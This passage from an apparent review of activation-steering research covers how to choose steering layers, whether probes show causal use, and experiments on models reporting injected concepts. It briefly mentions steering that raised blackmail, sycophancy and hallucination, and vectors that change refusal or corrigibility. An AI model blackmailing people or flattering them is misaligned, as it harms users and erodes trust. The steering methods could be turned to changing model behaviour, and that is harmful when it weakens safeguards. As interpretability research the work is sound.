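$d' = \dfrac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$,

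where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1 and the two sets hardly overlap.

One study steered Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers each) towards five behaviours at layers 10 to 31. At each layer, it used the best of five strengths between 1 and 10 times the vector. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the improvement at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best one raised this to 97%. For written answers, trying three layers in this way gave 90% to 100% of the improvement at the best layer, depending on which tokens were used to build the vector.

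This is the best evidence here that steering works where a model separates a concept clearly. But $d'$ and the steering vector are computed from the same two sets of activations, and when those sets overlap a lot, the difference of their means is less reliable. A layer with a high $d'$ might therefore yield a good vector whether or not the model uses the concept there.

The layer ranked highest by $d'$ was not always the best one to steer. Steering for hallucination in Gemma raised the measured success rate from 0.32 to 0.72 at the highest-ranked layer, but to 0.96 at the best layer. In Llama, steering for sycophancy at the highest-ranked layer slightly reduced the rate, from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference of only two questions out of 50. The sweep left out the first ten layers because they had worked poorly in earlier studies. This may have excluded useful layers, since steering from English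 to Spanish worked well at layers 5 to 7 of another Qwen model.

Injecting vectors at layers other than the one they came from would separate the vector's quality from the effect of its position. The features that McKenzie and colleagues used in Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50 but worked better at layer 33. They chose layer 33 after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence. Function vectors also worked well when injected at layers before the attention heads that produced them. A full experiment would take a vector from each layer and inject it at every other layer.

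### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Researchers sometimes choose a layer by training probes to detect the concept, assuming that steering works where the probes are accurate. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* shows one limit of this method. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes distinguished texts from two writing tasks with an accuracy of 1.000 at every candidate layer, from 10 to 23. Because the layers couldn't be ranked by accuracy, the experiment used the middle of the range, layers 16 to 18. The activations also included the writing instructions, which differed between the tasks, so the probes may have detected the instructions instead of the emotions.

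A probe can also detect information in layers where the model no longer uses it. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues could read an image's class from the image tokens throughout the network, including layers where removing those tokens barely affected the answer's coherence.

Kuli's probes could identify emotions at every layer of Moshi. With five options, including neutral, they were correct 47% of the time at layer 0, 60% at layer 8 and 55% at layer 24, compared with 20% for random guessing. But when Moshi was steered towards anger, an emotion classifier gave its speech an average probability of only 0.18 of being angry, compared with 0.72 for real angry recordings. The classifier gave the steered speech a higher probability, 0.33, of being happy. The steering vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar, so they didn't isolate distinctions that were present in the activations.

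Separation along a single direction can also mislead because it depends on which direction is chosen. *Selective Steering* reports that activations for harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct overlap in early layers, lie on opposite sides of zero in middle layers and move closer together in late ones. It concludes that the layers where the two have opposite signs are the best places to steer refusal. Vu and Nguyen also found the strongest separation at an intermediate depth, but they measured every layer along one refusal direction, the candidate most similar to all the others. If neighbouring layers have the most similar directions, this choice favours the middle layers.

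Removing a concept tests whether the model needs it at a given layer. When Srivastav removed the language component in early or middle layers of Qwen3.5 2B, the model's answers to Chinese prompts stayed close to their usual 89% Chinese characters. Removing it at layer 24 reduced this to 18%. Yet the English direction had changed the language of the answers when added at many earlier layers. Successful steering with a direction at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it there, perhaps because other directions or later layers carry the same information.

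### Comparing a steering vector with the model's own activations

The remaining premise is that later layers process the vector as they would the model's own representation. Shih and colleagues tested this on one task in each model, at a layer and strength where steering had worked well. For comparison, they ran the model on a prompt with correct examples and copied its last-token activation into the run with shuffled examples. Doing this at every remaining layer restored the right answer for all 64 prompts. The table shows the effect of other interventions as a share of that improvement.

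| Change at a single layer | Qwen2.5 7B, present to past tense, block 7 | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish, block 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at the chosen strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The model's own activation from a correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Vector for a different task, same length as the first | 0.67 | −0.03 |
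| Random direction, same length as the first | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The natural difference is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The successful vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At a natural length they had almost no effect, and the same was true of the activation that the model produces when it performs the task.

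So steering worked well at a layer where the activation at the steered token wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. In Qwen, it also worked with a vector for the wrong task. Successful steering at blocks 7 and 8 therefore isn't evidence that those blocks contain task information. The result doesn't rule out that they contain some, since the model might represent the task at other tokens or build its representation later.

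Another experiment by the same researchers is an example of stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to write down the state of a simple system after each move in a series. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they edited the activation of the token for that bit to encode the opposite value, without changing the visible text.

The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match, which a vector that just favoured one answer couldn't cause.

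A function vector for the first version also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. At most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the bit, so it mostly worked in some other way, even though the two methods gave similar answers.

### Early, middle and late stages of processing

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changes involving the first layer ruined predictions, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well, and overall the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Based on these results and other measurements, including some on Phi models, they suggested an influential four-stage account of what happens at different depths.

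| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines pieces of words and names using nearby text | Attention is mostly local, and deleting the first layer is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes improve quickly, but there is little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, more neurons raise the probability of particular tokens |
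| Residual sharpening | Removes unwanted candidates | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

Lad and colleagues measured progress towards the next token by applying the unembedding matrix to activations in the middle of the network. They also stressed that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may not follow the general pattern.

Later work has tested parts of this account. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some aspects of detokenization, the stage at which a model would join "Libert" and "arian" into one word, can be found in a model's weights without running the model. Each layer's relative contribution also drops around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which fits a change at about that depth. Neither result shows that all four stages occur in order.

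If this account is right, steering vectors for abstract concepts should work best during feature engineering, after the model has processed the meaning of the words but before it forms a prediction. Lad and colleagues cite earlier experiments on sentiment, truth and simple tasks in which interventions had the most effect at this stage. Two other results fit this account. Steering in LLaVA-NeXT weakened as the model stopped using the image tokens, and steering in Llama 3.3 70B worked well at layer 33, which is at 41% depth. The account is also consistent with the late-layer results, in which fixed vectors were weak near the output and a last-layer vector mainly changed the first word of the answer.

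Other sweeps fit this account less well. Trained vectors improved maths scores at most layers, with no sharp peak in the feature-engineering stage. Steering from English to Chinese worked best in the last third of Qwen3.5 2B, but steering from Chinese to English worked over a much broader range of layers. If the choice of language belongs to the prediction stage, that might explain the first result but not the second. Steering from English to Spanish had two separate peaks, which the account doesn't predict either. The best layer also depends on the behaviour. In some experiments, models were best at reporting a concept when it was injected about two thirds of the way through the model.

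The removal experiments weaken some of the evidence that fits the account. Lad and colleagues cite a simple-task experiment that used function vectors. Shih and colleagues later also used function vectors, and found that those added about a quarter of the way through the model had to remain in the residual stream until well past the midpoint. So even if a vector has the most effect when added at an early layer, the model may use it much later, during what the account calls prediction ensembling.

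## When a model can report an injected concept

A steered model's text usually shows the vector's effect, but showing the effect is different from reporting that something has changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can detect a vector added to their activations. The models correctly reported the vector most often when it was added at moderate strength and at one particular depth.

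### The injected-thought test

In the prompt, a user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept vector starting at the line break before this question and continuing to the end of the answer.

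Lindsey made vectors for 50 words by running prompts such as "Tell me about dust", recording the activation just before the answer, and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words. Lindsey then injected each vector at the layer it came from, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the vector, with 50 trials for each combination of model, strength and layer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. The claim could not come after the concept word, because a model could then say "dust" because of the steering and infer from its own text what had happened.

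Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, with the vector injected about two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well. With 50 trials, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting after a sweep inflates the rate slightly. The model never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without a vector, so even 11% is well above the highest plausible false-alarm rate.

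The failures varied with strength and layer. With a weak vector, the model usually reported detecting nothing. With a very strong one, it wrote about the concept instead of answering (the "vegetables" vector produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me"), and at even higher strengths the text became garbled. In some answers, the model denied any injection while the vector affected its words: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

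Injection worked less well at layers before or after the peak. At layers past the peak, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting a thought, or reported one only after the word had appeared. Lindsey quotes an answer in which the model began with a denial, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. After a late injection, few layers remain to turn the concept into a report.

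The vector's direction mattered as well as its length. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Subtracting a concept vector at strength 4 worked about as well as adding one, although the words the model then named followed no clear pattern.

### Accepting a word that the model didn't choose

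A second experiment worked best at a different layer. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" vector at the tokens of the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason.

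This effect was strongest for injections slightly past the model's halfway point. Injecting at two thirds of the depth, which worked best in the first experiment, didn't produce it. Adding the vector only at the later question about intent had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word.

In a third experiment, Lindsey again added the vectors at the tokens of a sentence, but let the model say for itself what word it was thinking about. The best layer was again two thirds of the way through the model. This experiment used the same vectors, steered positions and opening request as the "bread" experiment, so the difference in best layer must come from what the model had to do afterwards.

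### A detection circuit in Gemma

Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) looked for the mechanism that lets Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, report an injected concept. They tested 500 concepts with 100 trials each and measured detection separately from naming. They counted any coherent claim to notice an injected thought as detection. To measure naming, they started the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checked how the model continued.

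Gemma detected injections best when the vector was added at middle layers, but it named the concept more accurately towards the last layers. A correct report requires both, so correct reports were most common in between, at layer 37 with the vector multiplied by 4. At this setting, Gemma detected 38% of injections on average and had no false alarms. The detection rate ranged from 100% for "garlic" to zero for 63 of the 500 concepts, including "mirrors".

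Macar and colleagues studied the circuit using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward network with features that are easier to interpret. They found two kinds of features that matter for detection.

Gate features, which are mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active without steering and become less active as steering strength increases in either direction, so a plot of their activity against strength forms an upside-down V. On ordinary text, the most important one activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO".

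Evidence carriers are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes steadily more active as steering strength increases in the direction it responds to, and it suppresses the gates. Some respond to particular subjects, such as astronomy for the "constellations" vector, and others to general patterns such as interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little.

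A simplified version with two carriers shows how steady responses can produce the upside-down V. Suppose one carrier responds to positive strengths and the other to negative ones, and both suppress a gate whose unsteered activity is $b$:

$g(\alpha) = \max\big(0,\; b - w[\max(0,\alpha) + \max(0,-\alpha)]\big) = \max(0,\; b - w|\alpha|)$.

Here $w$ is how strongly the carriers suppress the gate. Moving in either direction lowers $g$, and once $g$ is low enough, the model no longer answers "No" by default.

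Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by swapping the values of features between steered and unsteered runs.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Steered run, up to 200 gates returned to unsteered values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Unsteered run, gates given their steered values | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Steered run, 441,000 carriers returned to unsteered values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
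| Unsteered run, carriers given their steered values | 0% | about 10.5% |

The small group of gates therefore has a large effect on detection, while the carriers affect it only in very large numbers. At steering strength 4, returning the carriers to their unsteered values also roughly doubled the main gate's activity, as expected from the proposed circuit. By contrast, changing the 200 features that most directly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection.

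The circuit appears to develop after pretraining. Gemma's base model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials both with and without an injection, and its gates had a much weaker upside-down V. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, injection made a useful difference only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and not after fine-tuning on good answers alone.

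### Detection in opposite directions

If a vector triggered detection only because it pointed along a single "say yes" direction, reversing it should push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested this by steering with the difference between two concept vectors, such as garlic minus trees, and then with the reverse, trees minus garlic.

Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of readily detected concepts (those with a detection rate of at least 32%), but in only 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected ones. A single direction can't explain this, because at most one of the two opposite vectors would then trigger detection. Subtracted vectors were similarly successful in Opus 4.1, which suggests that Claude's detection is also two-sided.

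Two-sided detection could also occur because a large change in any direction makes the model less sure of its answer. Since its usual answer to the detection question is a confident "No", losing confidence would make "Yes" more likely. The gates are compatible with this explanation too, since they respond before the word "no" in many kinds of text. Measuring the gates while a steered model answers unrelated questions would show how specific they are to detection.

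### A general shift towards "yes"

Lindsey anticipated part of this objection and injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Opus 4.1 didn't answer "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a shift in the logits, such as an injection raising the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3 on every question.

| Starting difference, "yes" minus "no" | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
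|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% |

The model would still almost always give the right answer about breathing underwater, while its answer to a less certain question would flip.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, therefore compared the logits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They rescaled the vectors to length 1 and added them at the tokens of one sentence. With a raw coefficient of 5 at layer 0, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on unrelated factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. This is strong evidence that Llama 8B's answers to the detection question contained no special information about the injection.

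In the 97.3% detection accuracy reported at that setting, any rise above the unsteered difference counts as a detection. The difference started at −3.96, and the model still favoured "no" on average after the injection.

Hahami and colleagues then tried tasks that a model can't solve just by answering "yes" more often. They added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked which one had changed. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and did best with a raw coefficient of 5 at layer 2. When they steered two sentences at different strengths, Llama picked the more strongly steered one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

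Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance for later injections. Hahami and colleagues found that after an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most towards the changed sentence. The correct answer gradually became readable between layers 4 and 20, so a late injection may leave too few layers for this process. But they used the same raw coefficients at every layer, so the late injections were also relatively weaker.

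The model might also solve the sentence task by naming whichever sentence attracts unusual attention, as it would pick out an odd sentence in ordinary text. It would then be responding to the injection, but it wouldn't need to represent the change as something that happened inside it.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections most often at layer 30, in the first third of their layers, with rates of 54% of coherent answers in Qwen and 32% in Llama. Neither model had a false alarm in its 30 to 50 control trials. They named the concept correctly much less often, with a rate of at most 14% at any layer.

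When Qwen detected a thought but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, but they should have been related to the injected concept if the models had partial access to its content. Macar and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma. Without an injection, it had no false alarms on trials numbered 1 to 10 but reliably reported apples when the prompt read "Trial 30".

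When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, it still claimed to detect thoughts about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often, especially for injections at later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, the right word first appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. It seems the model first reports a change, and continued steering then sometimes pushes it to say the right word.

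Whether these models detect an injected concept depends on the concept, though "content-agnostic" is a fair description of what they can report. In Gemma, some concepts triggered detection every time and others never did. Many of the carriers respond to particular subjects, but the gates combine their signals into a yes-or-no decision, which could discard information about the subject.

The most revealing controls were questions that resembled the detection question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where it distinguished the two well, a strength of 6 times the vector made it report a feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent answers and agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The raw detection rate therefore overstates real detection, but Lederman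 and Mahowald conclude that some remains because, at the best layers, Qwen claimed an injection of its own more often than it made these other claims.

Another objection is that a model might claim to detect a thought only because this lets it mention the word. Lindsey tested this by telling Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Gemma and Qwen3 235B also kept moderate detection rates without false alarms under this prompt and under one that described injections as rare.

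### A signal that weakens in the final layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while it processed an opening exchange with fixed text, then switched the steering off before asking about the injection. Any later sign of the injection had to come from the key-value cache. The model couldn't infer it from its own words, because those were the same in every trial.

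By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The probability of "yes" also barely changed on questions with obvious answers, but this is weaker evidence against a general bias toward "yes" than it looks. The detection question's rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 80, and the same multiplication would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%. Questions on which the model was unsure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better comparison. Their probability of "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points, and under several prompts it rose more than the detection question's did.

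Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to give the number of the injected concept in a list of nine, shuffled between trials. Because the answer was a number, a tendency to say the concept word wouldn't help. Reading the answer from layer 62, they recovered up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, so the cache had kept information about what they injected. With the best prompt, the model picked "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". As they acknowledge, the model could use a lingering representation of programming to choose the matching number without recognizing that anyone had injected it.

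To see where the answer formed, they applied the unembedding matrix to the activations at each layer. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48, peaked between layers 58 and 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two larger models on trials where the model answered "no". In the middle layers, injection often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but this increase shrank near the output. On simple factual questions, injection lowered those odds. For those models, this difference is better evidence against a general shift towards "yes" than counts of answers are.

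The late gates in Gemma might explain why the signal weakens, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether Qwen has the same circuit. Post-training could also train models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Some failures at low strength therefore come from refusal behavior that suppresses reports, not only from vectors too weak to detect.

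The effect of the prompt also differs between models. The document that helped Qwen 32B lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, where guessing would give 50%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also discuss *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, a 2026 re-examination by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel. It reports that models which pass the detection test can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input text. If so, they may be detecting that something is unusual without identifying whether the change was to their activations or to the text.

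Training can make a model report injected concepts more often without improving its self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and kept it active in every trial. On concepts left out of the training, it raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. But in a separate test, the same vector made Gemma worse at recognizing answers that someone else had written on its behalf, and the share it identified fell from 36% to 16%.

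## When steering has the opposite of the intended effect

Adding a vector for a concept sometimes makes a model express the concept less. Researchers have described several findings as a reversal of sign, but these findings have different causes.

| Kind of reversal | What happens |
|---|---|
| Negated vector | Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect of adding it, as intended |
| Curve that turns over | A small addition has the intended effect, and a larger one undoes or reverses it |
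| Input that responds the wrong way | The vector works on average but has the opposite effect on some prompts |
| Inverted vector | Activations lie further along the vector when the concept is present, yet adding the vector suppresses the concept on average |
| Change between layers | The same direction promotes the concept at one layer and suppresses it at another |

Experimenters can easily mistake an effect that changes direction at higher strengths for an inverted vector. For example, blackmail rose and then fell as the strength of the anger vector increased, so an experimenter who tested only the highest strength might have seen only the fall. The slope near zero strength distinguishes the two cases, because it has the wrong sign only if the vector is inverted.

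Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort strength curves into monotonic curves, breakdowns, and mode switches. In a mode switch, the effect reverses while the text stays coherent. An inverted vector can also produce a monotonic curve, so an experimenter has to record whether the effect rises or falls as strength increases.

### When subtracting the vector works, and when it doesn't

In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) gives an example where subtracting a steering vector worked as intended. Zhao steered Qwen3.5 0.8B at layer 12 of 24 with a vector for a concise persona, rescaled to length 1. Answers averaged 199 characters without steering, 177 with the vector added and 216 with it subtracted. Adding and subtracting the vector moved all six of Zhao's measures in opposite directions.

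This shows that the sign matters, but it doesn't show that the vector isolates concision, because vectors for other personas, such as an honest one, had 94% to 99% of the effect.

Negation can also fail because both signs do the same thing. Let $f(\alpha)$ be the change in a score relative to no steering. It splits into a part that flips with the sign and a part that doesn't:

$f_{\text{flip}}(\alpha) = \dfrac{f(\alpha) - f(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad f_{\text{same}}(\alpha) = \dfrac{f(\alpha) + f(-\alpha)}{2}$.

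In the Norwegian study of moral values, Andersen and Dichas added their loyalty-against-betrayal vector, multiplied by +5 and −5, to Gemma 4. The last two columns show their scores split this way.

| Foundation | Unsteered | Change at +5 | Change at −5 | Part that flips | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | −7.7 | −4.8 | −1.45 | −6.25 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | −7.8 | −5.0 | −1.40 | −6.40 |
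| Loyalty | 24.2 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +2.35 | +3.35 |
| Authority | 22.1 | +8.3 | +3.3 | +2.50 | +5.80 |
| Purity | 24.7 | +5.9 | +1.6 | +2.15 | +3.75 |

Each foundation's score moved in the same direction under positive and negative steering. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered the loyalty score, but it raised the score slightly. Most of each change moved the scores towards their common average of about 28, which suggests the model's answers depended less on the content of the questions.

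The smaller part makes more sense. It raises loyalty, authority and purity, which moral foundations theory groups as values that bind communities, and lowers care and fairness, which concern individuals. So the vector seems to carry some relevant information, though it doesn't single out loyalty. This evidence is only suggestive, because the vector came from one pair of prompts and was tested at one strength in each direction.

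The flattening also made the study's measure of similarity to Norwegian respondents misleading. Steering Gemma towards betrayal reduced the distance between its profile and the human average from 5.42 to 1.87, because the human profile is flatter than Gemma's.

*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports a related result from multiplying the activations of labelled neurons by negative numbers in a model of protein sequences. Negating the neurons for low molecular weight made the proteins heavier, as expected, but so did negating the neurons for high molecular weight. Negation worked as intended for a score of how strongly a protein repels water.

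Measuring only the size of an effect doesn't show whether steering worked in the intended direction. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered Mistral 7B with emotion vectors while it answered a German voter-advice questionnaire. Positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right, but the ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. They argue that safety audits should report the direction of an effect as well as how the effect varies with steering strength. The advice is sound, but their evidence on direction comes from one model because the other two models' answers barely varied.

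### Inputs that respond the wrong way

Early steering studies mostly reported averages over many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts instead. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality or opinions, and used them to steer Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 of 32 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21 of 40.

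For each prompt, one study measured the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. It did this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5 times the vector, and fitted a straight line through the results. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour, and such a prompt is called anti-steerable. On several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable.

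Competition between tokens can't explain this, because the difference between two logits doesn't depend on any other token.

Some prompts are anti-steerable because of the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that "A" and "B" matched the behaviour equally often, as did "Yes" and "No". The models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other, and the easier one varied between datasets.

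Such a bias can reverse the effect on half of the prompts. Suppose, for example, that a vector raises the matching answer by 0.5 relative to the other one, and also raises "A" by 0.8 relative to "B". The total shift is +1.3 when "A" is the matching answer and −0.3 when "B" is. The average is still +0.5, so the vector appears to work. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of prompts in many of the datasets that were hard to steer, and in some cases one cluster had negative slopes.

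*TopoSteer* (2026) finds a direction in this kind of data that it calls the answer-polarity axis. Activations form two groups along this axis, depending on which answer the experimenter labelled as matching the behaviour, but the axis carries almost no information about the behaviour itself.

Answer format can't be the whole cause, because it left most of the variation unexplained in many datasets. A poor choice of layer is also an unlikely cause. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on the datasets where steering had worked worst, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so much of the problem probably lies in the datasets or in the behaviours they describe.

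Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict anti-steerable prompts. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, mostly at a strength of 1. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

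Two measurements predicted the failures. One was how well the positive and negative examples separated along the steering vector, measured by $d'$, the index later used to help choose injection layers. The other was whether the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. When these differences pointed in many directions, their average matched few of them, and steering worked badly.

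Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. The 2025 study compared seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. For the same behaviour, different formats produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format was clearly more reliable than the others.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, Braun (2026) concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that a model represents non-linearly. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may instead combine several behaviours that the model treats separately. Both explanations predict the same scattered activation differences, so we can't tell from these measurements which is right. Under either explanation, one would expect a vector that separates the two classes well to at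 least push in the right direction.

### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

In individual attention heads, a vector that separates two classes well often fails to steer the model as intended. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, which a matrix converts to the width of the residual stream before the layer adds it to the stream. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered single heads by adding a difference-of-means vector to the head's output. Some of these vectors separated the two classes almost perfectly but, on average, had the opposite of the intended effect.

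The experiments tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept a more harmful goal).

An inverted-steering vector must meet three criteria. They use $G(\alpha)$, the average concept score at strength $\alpha$, and apply only to strengths at which the answers remain usable.

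1. The vector detects the concept. The inner product between the head's output and the vector ranks positive examples above negative ones, with an AUROC above some threshold.
2. The inverted effect is large. The effect score is $\max_{\alpha \le 0} G(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha \ge 0} G(\alpha)$, which compares the highest score under subtraction with the lowest score under addition.
3. The response is roughly monotonic. The monotonicity score is the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $G(\alpha)$, and must be strongly negative. At −1, every increase in strength lowers the concept score.

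The third test is necessary because a curve that rises and then falls can pass the second. Suppose the concept score is 0.5 without steering, rises to 0.7 at a moderate strength and falls to 0.3 at a high one. The effect score is at least 0.2, even though the vector worked as intended at the moderate strength.

In the multiple-choice experiments, Torop and colleagues steered every head that detected the concept well, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85, at more than 40 strengths. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they picked the three strongest inverted and three strongest regular vectors, then retested them on new questions. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, an effect score of 0.5 and a monotonicity score of −1. They also found one inverted vector in Llama 3.1 8B and one in Ministral 8B.

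Three examples per combination show that inverted vectors exist, but not how common they are. The table therefore counts all strong cases in Gemma, meaning those with a monotonicity score above 0.8 or below −0.8. The counts are summed over the five concepts, so the same head can be counted more than once.

| Where the vector acts | Candidates | Inverted, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | Regular, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
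|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 / 42 / 21 | 95 / 52 / 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 8 |

Among heads with a strong and consistent effect, inverted vectors were almost as common as regular ones. So for a single head in Gemma, knowing that a vector detects a concept barely helps predict whether adding or subtracting the vector will promote that concept.

Inversion was rare and weak in layer outputs, which form the residual stream, where most steering experiments add their vectors. The largest inverted effect was 0.25, for refusal at layer 29 of 48. If inverted effects of at least 0.3 were as common in layer outputs as in heads, about seven of the 91 candidates would be expected to show one, but none did. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 91 candidates aren't independent tests, and the count covers only Gemma.

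Inverted and regular vectors came from nearly the same depths. The table shows the narrowest band of layers that contains at least 80% of the 15 selected vectors of each kind.

| Model | Layers | Inverted | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 20–24 | 20–23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 24–29 | 21–28 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 15–17 | 13–16 |

Anti-steerable prompts are a different problem from inverted vectors. They are usually a minority of prompts, and they occur mainly with vectors that separate the classes poorly. An inverted vector separates the classes well but has the wrong effect on average, so an experimenter can correct it by changing its sign.

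### How a detector can lower what it detects

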